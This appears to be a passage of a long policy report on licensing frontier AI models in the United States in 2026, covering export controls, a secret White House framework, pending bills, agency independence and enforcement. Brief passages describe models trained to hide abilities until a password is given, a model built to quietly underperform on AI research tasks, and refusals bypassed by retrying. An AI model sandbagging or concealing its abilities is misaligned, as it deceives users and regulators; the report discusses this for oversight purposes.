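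The legal basis was also uncertain. Customers abroad use a model like Mythos by sending questions to computers in the United States, so the model itself does not leave the country. Reddie considers it unsettled whether existing law treats this use as an export.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. In a letter that Reddie quotes, he wrote that "a license will no longer be required" to provide Mythos 5 to named organizations and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In return, according to Lutnick's account in Rinehart, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for its current and future models. Anthropic described its technical changes only vaguely.

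OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day that Lutnick sent his letter. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

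The government then appeared to become involved in choosing early users, too. In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials now decided which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House maintained that participation was "voluntary" (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

### An unpublished framework

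On August 3, an official said the voluntary framework was final, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Some details emerged after officials met large technology companies on August 4, including a planned exemption for lower-cost "open" models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

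By September, groups on the left and right were asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read it, but most open-source developers had not received a preview. On September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

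The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a license to train or release a frontier model in the United States. Developers instead face an executive order requesting cooperation, this framework, and export controls that the government has shown it is willing to use.

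### Whether the government was licensing models

Conner argues in his August article that a series of steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. The administration was deciding what standards new models had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. It called the framework voluntary, but every developer had watched Anthropic lose access to its own market, so Conner considers OpenAI's agreement two weeks later voluntary in name only.

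People with different politics share this judgment. Conner works for a progressive think tank. Rinehart, in an article published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls the arrangement "an ad hoc licensing regime" in which a company's freedom to release a model increasingly depends on meeting standards that officials devise in secret.

The text of the order supports the White House's position. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the framework it describes is closer to voluntary disclosure. Nothing in it allows an official to refuse a release. A developer could ignore the framework without breaking the law, so the framework does not meet the definition of a license.

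The definition fits the export controls much better. For 18 days from June 12, Anthropic legally needed a license to give foreign nationals access to its newest models, apart from the exceptions Lutnick made on June 26. This was licensing in the ordinary legal sense, but it applied to exports. Anthropic could still legally offer the models to Americans, but the controls kept them from the whole public because it could not check its users' nationality quickly enough. A company with a reliable way to do so might have kept serving Americans.

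The delay of GPT-5.6 fits the looser idea of de facto licensing, in which a developer needs consent in practice though no law requires it. Altman's remark shows that OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted, and the company waited for the government before releasing the model broadly. It is harder to establish that OpenAI needed consent, because nobody knows what officials would have done if it had refused. OpenAI might have agreed out of goodwill, or because it shared the government's concern about hacking. But the government had a ready means of punishing a refusal and had just used it on a competitor, so it is reasonable to call the events of June and July de facto licensing. It is less certain that the term fits the system that followed, because people who have not read the framework cannot tell whether it gives officials any way to block a release.

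A developer may be worse off under this arrangement than under a licensing statute, because it has no published standard to meet and officials have no deadline to decide. If they ask it to wait, it may have no formal decision to challenge, and under its Federal Register text the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The First Amendment might still offer some protection. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had only advised distributors which books were objectionable, because the advice carried a threat of prosecution. OpenAI would have had to show a comparable threat and persuade a court that releasing a model is speech. The company also had a commercial reason not to sue, since it had a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems.

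Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee, or approving a model from a company the president's family had invested in while holding back a rival's. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and bases its concern on the administration's record, including its legal fight to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and an executive order against "woke AI." If officials made approval conditional on particular political content, the First Amendment objection would be far stronger than it is for a hacking test.

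Conner accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Supporters of a licensing statute can cite the episode as evidence that a government alarmed by a model will act even without one, using worse procedures, and opponents can cite it as an example of how officials might use their discretion once they have it.

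### What the bills in Congress would create

Several bills would write federal oversight of frontier models into law. The table compares three bills from 2026 with one that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

| Bill | What a developer must do before release | Who could stop a model | License for models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, if it is large enough | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | No; a power to halt |
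| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing that needs approval, but it must be able to shut the model down | The Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident | No; a power to halt |
| Secure AI Development Act | Give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days ahead | Nobody, on the basis of the test results | Neither |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Submit the model for federal testing | The government, by withholding clearance | Closest to a license |

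Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and places more duties on larger developers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also face an assessment of whether its precautions were adequate.

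The bill's licenses are for the organizations that carry out those assessments. To get one, an organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. It could lose the license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give it a reason to be strict. The developer would still decide whether to release each model, using a process it must explain in its published framework.

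PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, describes an exception for emergencies, in which the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For Larch, the government would have to show a danger of that size, whereas a licensing board could refuse a certificate because the developer's evidence was incomplete.

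The FRONTIER Act also gives the Commerce Department no power to lower the 10^26-operation threshold, though the department could raise it as ordinary models grew past it. If better algorithms made a dangerous model possible with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another act to cover it. The bill was waiting in two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

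Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply later in a model's life (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). It would require companies to be able to shut down any AI system whose training computation cost more than $100 million. By default, the requirement would apply only to companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year and offer them to others. After a "covered incident," the Homeland Security Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

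Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include loss of control, which the bill defines broadly enough to cover a system pursuing, outside of tests, any goal its developer or operator did not intend. An AI agent that misunderstood a routine instruction might qualify, although the response would have to be proportionate. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects more generally that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what gets shut off and when a shutdown is justified.

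A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, so the company, rather than the government, would have to start the case.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require developers to give the government early access to their models and then wait 21 days before releasing them. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would not need approval after that, and would not have to fix what the National Security Agency found. Larch's developer could therefore release the model after the wait even if the agency had found that it could break into most company networks. The 2025 bill from Hawley and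 Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run a compulsory testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorized the government's action against Fable 5. If the cause was a jailbreak that might help attackers, no covered incident had yet occurred. But the bill would not change the Commerce Department's export powers, so an administration that could not meet the bill's test could send another letter like that of June 12. For this reason, the Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses.

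## The licensing agency's expertise and independence

If Congress passed a licensing statute and the courts upheld it, federal staff would have to review Larch's application. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government can hire and keep enough people qualified to do this. Other scholars worry more about whom those people would answer to. They gained a new reason to worry in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire a commissioner of an agency that Congress had designed to be independent.

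### What the agency's staff would do

Guha and colleagues write that a licensing agency defines criteria, approves applications, monitors for violations and revokes licenses. A frontier AI agency would also have to test models, or at least repeat some of the developer's tests, and reach its decisions before the models were out of date. The table shows roughly what each task would require in a case like Larch's.

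| Task | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Write criteria | Machine-learning researchers, and specialists in hacking, biology and any other danger the law covers | Developers' training plans and unpublished test results |
| Test models | Engineers who can draw out a model's best performance, and skilled attackers | The model's internals, a version without safeguards, and plenty of computing power |
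| Decide on time | Enough reviewers to follow several training runs at once, and lawyers to write decisions that survive a lawsuit | Results from each checkpoint as soon as the developer has them |
| Monitor | Inspectors, security experts and incident investigators | Data centers, incident reports and updated versions of the model |
| Revoke | Lawyers, and senior officials willing to act against a large company | Evidence that a court will accept, and information about who depends on the model |

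Testing is probably the hardest of these to staff. If Larch scores badly on a hacking test, the tester has to know whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. People with that skill can work for the developers instead. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. It also blames outdated federal hiring procedures for the difficulty of hiring.

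A staff shortage does more damage under licensing than under registration. A registry without enough staff reads its filings late, but a licensing agency must either delay models or approve them without examining them properly. Guha and colleagues add that frequent license renewals would increase the agency's workload.

The government is better prepared to assess a developer's security than its models' safeguards. Winter and Bullock point out that no AI developer has decades of experience running anything as complex as the federal system of classified information and security clearances. Officials could draw on the government's experience with that system when inspecting Larch's data center, but they would have much less experience to draw on when checking whether determined users could get past its models' refusals.

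### Drug reviews and the pace of AI releases

The FDA's record shows that a federal agency can license AI products in large numbers. It has approved 950 AI medical devices, including 221 in 2023, up from 64 in 2018. By comparison, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies only about 34 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028. But each medical device has a narrow purpose, and the FDA had almost three decades to learn how to review them.

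Its record on speed is less encouraging for AI. The median drug review time fell from 2.8 years to 10.1 months by 2018. The actual fall was probably larger, because the earlier figure includes priority applications, which get faster reviews, and the later one does not.

Even ten months is long compared with the pace of releases in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each followed one major model with another within about three months. A 10.1-month review of GPT-5.6 starting on the day it was announced in June would end in late April 2027, and a 2.8-year review would end in 2029. Licensing would slow releases, so the agency might not face a queue this long, but developers and their customers would have to wait.

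Planning the final tests during training, as in *Certified Safe*, would give the agency more time. Larch's training and pause, for example, lasted 129 days. It would also require a larger staff. If 34 training runs a year each lasted 87 days, about eight would be under way at any time, and each would need its own inspectors and board. Recent American schemes allow far less time. The June 2026 executive order provides for up to 30 days of government access, and the Secure AI Development Act for 21. That may be enough to measure how well a model hacks, but it is hardly enough to work through a full certification basis.

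### The American and British testing institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the United States has to a staff for such an agency. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to House appropriators, puts the center's fiscal 2026 allocation at $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million and reports that the administration requested $28 million for 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told a House hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

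If CAISI received the $28 million and spent all of it on licensing 34 models, it would have about $820,000 for each. Larch's developer would spend about $418 million on chips alone, at the earlier price of $2 an hour.

Winter and Bullock estimate that the UK AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, or around $100 million a year. Two successive British governments have made hiring researchers from leading AI companies one of the institute's main performance targets. Winter and Bullock still think the institute's funding is far below what a government should spend if it takes seriously the possibility that AI will transform society within a decade.

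The institutes have tested models before release, sometimes together, and the British one has shared its results with CAISI. They test with the developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. Outsiders have little basis for judging how well the American tests work. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official did not immediately name even the metrics when the administration finalized its voluntary framework. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) described CAISI as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

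### One agency or many

Most licensing proposals would put a single body in charge. Guha and colleagues object that existing agencies already oversee many high-risk uses of AI and have built their own expertise. A new agency that licensed diagnostic software, for example, would have to repeat the FDA's work or find a way to use the FDA's experts.

This is a serious objection to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which would license AI for high-risk situations as well as general-purpose models. It is weaker against a license for Larch, because no existing agency has the job of approving general-purpose models. A central agency would also need to recruit scarce testers only once, while a dozen agencies trying to examine Larch would compete for the same people.

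Some overlap with other agencies would remain even if the license covered only the most serious dangers. The National Security Agency has experts on hacking, and the Department of Energy has experts on nuclear weapons. The AI agency would need to borrow them quickly and share secret test results with them. Winter and Bullock warn that a government cannot improvise secure channels in an emergency. The Ada Lovelace Institute's two-stage scheme divides the work sensibly, but some products would have to wait for two agencies.

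### How procedure can restrain politics

An agency needs independence from the companies it licenses, to avoid capture, and from politicians who want to reward or punish those companies. Dean Ball considers the second problem in *Leviathan Waking*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He imagines a United States with a large drug industry, no FDA, and government officials who boast that they will never license medicines. A company releases a valuable but risky drug, a few patients end up in the hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Nobody can tell whether officials want a remedy for this side effect, a remedy for all side effects, or an apology. Ball thinks this is roughly what happened to Anthropic that June.

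The FDA cannot turn down a drug without notice or explanation. Its statute lists the grounds for refusal, and the agency has to explain in detail and in writing what is wrong. The company can appeal within the agency and eventually to the courts. Ball defends the kind of institution that stands between politicians' impulses and private companies, though he says he is not calling for an "FDA for AI." He wants Congress to pass a law that restrains both industry and government.

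Ball thinks the political process can handle some decisions about AI. For example, Anthropic initially designed Fable 5 to give worse answers on some AI research tasks without telling users, and soon backed down after complaints. In Ball's view, people can judge whether that practice is fair without running tests. But the severity of a jailbreak is a technical matter, and in his account the officials who judged one in June had little time, little technical background and a prejudice against the company.

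The safeguards Ball describes would help Larch's developer most if the agency refused its application, because the developer could read the agency's reasons and then fix the fault or sue. They would help less if officials never reached a decision, unless the statute also set a deadline. They would do very little about a license granted as a favor, because the recipient would have no reason to appeal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly addresses this problem by letting members of the public comment on license applications or take part in hearings, an arrangement that Guha and colleagues call rare.

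In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) expects that officials who declare a model unfit for release will often be able to avoid effective review by citing technical details or confidentiality. A written decision restrains them only if someone outside the executive branch can read it and understand the evidence.

### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

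For most of the past century, Congress could also protect an agency's leaders from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission was the standard example. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was mainly legislative and judicial. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had held that presidents could fire officials who did executive work.

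In March 2025, President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of the legal grounds for removal. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it for him. The commission exercised that power by issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in the name of the United States.

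A licensing commission would do much the same work, writing criteria, ruling on applications and penalizing developers that went ahead without permission. Wilf-Townsend concludes that the decision rules out an independent federal AI agency, including the "independent oversight body" in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. Congress could still create a commission with members from both parties and fixed terms, but the president could dismiss any member over a vote on Larch.

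The Federal Reserve is the main exception, and it would be hard to copy. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, a Federal Reserve governor kept her post. Lawyers disagree about how much that case settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes it as upholding the governors' protection from dismissal. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. Either way, the Federal Reserve's special position depends on its resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States, and an AI agency has no comparable predecessor.

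The Court also distinguished executive power from the power merely to investigate or inform. Congress might therefore try to protect the independence of the people who test models, but not of those who grant the licenses, perhaps by having the testers report to Congress. According to the National Law Review, there is little room for such bodies.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, wants a similar division of labor without job protections. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, he proposes that CAISI and accredited private testers establish what a model can do and that politicians decide what to do about it. His plan relies on CAISI publishing its findings, but according to ABC News, by November CAISI had stopped publishing and its staff were reporting to the White House. Private testers might keep the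 facts public, but they could not make a president act on them.

Some commentators think the ruling changes little. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that presidents could already set a commission's direction by choosing its members and leaders. The FDA's example partly supports this view, because the president has always been able to fire its commissioner. Whatever independence the agency has comes from its procedures and career scientists.

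For an agency like that, the larger danger may be to its staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* could affect civil service protections, which the Court did not address directly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, found the opinion broad enough that it could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. If courts read it that way, a president could fire the examiner who found Larch dangerous and have someone else write the decision.

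Congress can still regulate how a commission votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority, so that the president's party could not act alone. Under a licensing law, these rules could have perverse results. A model backed by three of five commissioners would stay off the market if it needed four votes for a license, but would stay on sale if the commission needed four votes to halt it. A president could also fire enough members to break the quorum, and no new model could then get a license until the Senate confirmed replacements.

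### Building the agency first

Winter and Bullock would postpone the decision about licensing. Under the strategy they call radical optionality, governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate well. They oppose an FDA-style license today because governments have been bad at predicting where a technology will go, and because rules are hard to change once in place. But recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and designing flexible powers takes years, so they argue that a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

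Winter and Bullock would start by writing CAISI into law, with more money and a wider mandate. Developers would report to the government and submit to audits, and employees who disclosed serious dangers would have legal protection. Agencies could pay experts more and call on a "reserve corps" from the private sector in an emergency. They expect this to place very little burden on developers. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

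Supporters of licensing could accept nearly all of this, and Anderljung and colleagues also put investment in standards and evaluations first. It is less clear whether an agency can learn to license without doing any licensing. The FDA gained much of its knowledge of medical AI by ruling on real applications, with the power to demand more evidence. Guha and colleagues suggest a halfway step, the regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Sandbox pilots in financial technology improved communication between regulators and companies and informed later rules.

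Winter and Bullock acknowledge that officials with new powers may be too eager to use them, and they rely on Congress and the White House for oversight. After *Slaughter*, the White House has all the control it needs for this, so protection against political misuse would have to come mostly from Congress and the courts. Their strategy also depends on Congress funding expertise well before it is needed, which CAISI's budget suggests will be difficult.

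Applicants could fund the agency instead. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and the FDA committed to targets for faster reviews. The 2.8-year median comes from the years just before that change. If an AI agency needed $100 million a year and divided it among 34 models, each developer would owe about $3 million, less than 1 percent of what Larch's developer would spend on chips. Fees would not raise salaries unless Congress also loosened the civil service pay rules, and they could not cover the years of preparation before the first application. They would also make the agency's income depend on the companies it reviews.

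The quickest option would be to put the agency in an existing department, probably Commerce, where CAISI already works alongside the officials who license exports. Before *Slaughter*, one objection was that a department head answers to the president. The members of a separate commission now do too, so the agency would lose less independence by being in a department. Congress would still have to deal with CAISI's conflicting duties. Under the 2027 budget request, the center would test American models for dangerous abilities and also promote their adoption around the world. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, which is partly why Congress broke it up in 1974.

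## Enforcing licenses against evasion, open-weight models and foreign developers

Even an expert, independent agency can review only the models that developers bring to it. A developer might train a model in secret, use one inside the company without permission, or publish one from a country where American law does not apply. Critics have argued since 2023 that the government could not stop such developers without extraordinary powers.

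### The argument that governments cannot enforce a license

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in a June 2023 essay for AI as Normal Technology that malicious developers can ignore a license requirement. The government therefore has to look for unlicensed training, and one suggestion is to make data centers report any customer who uses more than a certain amount of computing power. But as training gets cheaper, the reporting threshold has to fall, and officials have to watch more and more customers. They predicted "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and a need for unprecedented international cooperation. They thought secrecy would not help much, because several groups had already published their code and training methods in full. They acknowledged that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain a few years at most.

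Kapoor and Narayanan thought a developer could train Falcon, an open model, for less than $1 million. Falcon's developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the hourly prices Kapoor and Narayanan quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip, the run would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. It would have cost less than $1 million only at a price below $1.81 per chip-hour, which is near the bottom of their range, although they note that bulk buyers generally pay less than the hourly rate.

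Falcon's training also used far less compute than the 10^26 FLOP at which most proposals would require a license. An A100 can perform at most about 3 x 10^14 operations a second, so the whole run used no more than about 6 x 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of that threshold. The example shows how little compute a developer needs to build a model somewhat behind the frontier, but not that anyone could hide a training run at the frontier.

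### Finding an unlicensed training run

Supporters of licensing reply that frontier training takes too much money and hardware to hide. *Certified Safe* rates secret training as a "shallow" problem, one that regulators can readily solve, because few data centers are capable of it. It also noted in 2024 that owners of the largest computing clusters, those capable of 10^20 operations a second, had to report their location and capacity to the government. But that requirement came from an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded, so a licensing law would have to restore it.

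The government could also search for clusters that nobody reported. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be to escape detection. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test the paper cites, a classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

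These limits suit a threshold of 10^26 FLOP fairly well. If each chip sustains 4 x 10^14 operations a second, as Larch's do, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to reach the threshold and 1,000 chips need almost eight years. A developer training in secret would therefore have to either use a building that satellites can pick out or spend years training. The old reporting rule would not have applied to the 10,000-chip cluster, which has about a tenth of the capacity that triggered a report.

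If the threshold fell to 10^25, however, 1,000 chips could reach it in 290 days in an ordinary-looking building. If algorithmic progress continues at its fourfold annual rate, a threshold meant to contain a fixed level of ability would have to fall that far in about 20 months. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a "few years" may therefore have been too long for that kind of license. Detection would remain useful for a license that covers only the largest training runs of the day.

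Developers can also hide their data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities with as many as 100,000 H100s, the size of Larch's cluster. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data center. For such reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for data centers. This is practical for new chips because very few companies can make advanced ones, but older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organization Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million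 would remain unaccounted for.

All three papers are about treaties between countries that may be trying to deceive each other. An American agency enforcing a license at home would have an easier task, because Congress could let it enter suspicious buildings and demand records from electricity companies and chip sellers.

### What cloud companies would report

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that these companies follow rules like those banks use to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would check who each customer is and who really owns or controls it. It would also watch for warning signs, such as a customer that buys far more computing power than its stated project needs, or that appears to be training a model after saying it would only run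 one. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, explain how a government could tie such checks to a license. Only approved customers could rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, and regulators would inspect the cloud companies' customer records and usage logs.

Suppose Larch's developer never applied for a license and rented 50,000 chips from each of two cloud companies, keeping both orders below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting orders this way to splitting payments to avoid money-laundering reports. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information to spot such schemes, and *Certified Safe* would require a license for training near the threshold as well as above it. But a company that trains in its own data centers has no outside supplier to report it, so the agency would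 need its own inspectors or instruments there.

One such instrument is a power meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect training that an operator has disguised as running finished models. It catches most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. For Larch, that would add almost $390 million to a chip bill of $418 million. The method works only in data centers where officials can install a meter, so it cannot find hidden data centers.

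A developer could also spread training over many small sites connected by the internet. The largest models companies had trained this way used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. Epoch AI concluded that such runs will probably never match frontier runs but could become much larger, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports. They therefore threaten a low licensing threshold more than a high one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps improving, even frontier runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

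### Secret use inside a company

*Certified Safe* treats the unauthorized use of legally trained models as a much greater concern, rating it a "deep" problem that needs significant further work. During Larch's six-week pause, for example, the developer could copy the half-trained model and let its own engineers use it. An inspector looking for illegal training would find none, and the computers running Larch would look much like computers running an approved model. A developer could also get a certificate for one model and quietly offer customers another, or train a model to hide its best abilities until someone enters a password.

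*Certified Safe* would rely partly on employees to report such conduct, and recommends legal protection and possibly rewards for those who do. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. It gave regulators false and incomplete explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied supervisors and told the regulators about the devices. The case shows how valuable a whistleblower can be, but also how long a large company can mislead a regulator that tests its products.

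Developers also have a commercial reason to obey. Frontier models fall behind within about a year, so a company that deceives the agency will soon need its approval again, and may then face stricter and slower reviews. *Certified Safe* concludes that only extraordinary circumstances are likely to tempt a company to cheat, but adds that the temptation grows when a company thinks immensely valuable AI is close. If a model could greatly speed up its developer's research, using it secretly might be worth more than any future license, and secret use could also be most dangerous then.

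### Models that anyone can download

A deployment licensing requirement can stop an American company from publishing a model's weights. Amazon, for instance, would have needed permission before it released Ergo, the most capable American open-weight model, on December 1, 2026.

The agency could not reverse that decision. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. In the institute's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. The agency would therefore have to judge an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards, and it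 could not settle for a narrower release the way the board did with Larch.

American law can also reach a foreign developer that wants American customers. Congress could ban the sale of unlicensed models, as it does with unapproved foreign drugs, and forbid American cloud companies to host them. But a developer that gives its model away may not care about the American market. On June 13, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

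To keep such a model from Americans, the government would have to police what people download and run, which becomes harder as capable models get smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Officials would have no data center to inspect when a model runs on such a card. Policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

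### How much time a license would buy

If foreign developers will eventually publish an equally capable model, refusing a license only delays the danger. The length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

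Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had caught up enough to make restrictions on Anthropic's model pointless. That was premature, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

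Suppose the agency refuses to license Larch because it is too good at hacking. If open-weight developers stay six to seven months behind, the public will be able to download an equally capable hacking model, without reliable safeguards, about half a year after Larch would have been released. For a danger that depends on general ability, the refusal might delay public access by only three months. A ten-month review like the FDA's would end after the open-weight model was released. Even a 30-day review would take up about a third of the three-month gap.

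The real delay could be longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their technical lead larger than the public gap. Open-weight developers can also train on the outputs of closed models, which they could not do with Larch if it stayed off the market. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

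A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models. A staged license would let security companies repair flaws with Larch before criminals had anything similar, while an outright refusal would waste much of that time.

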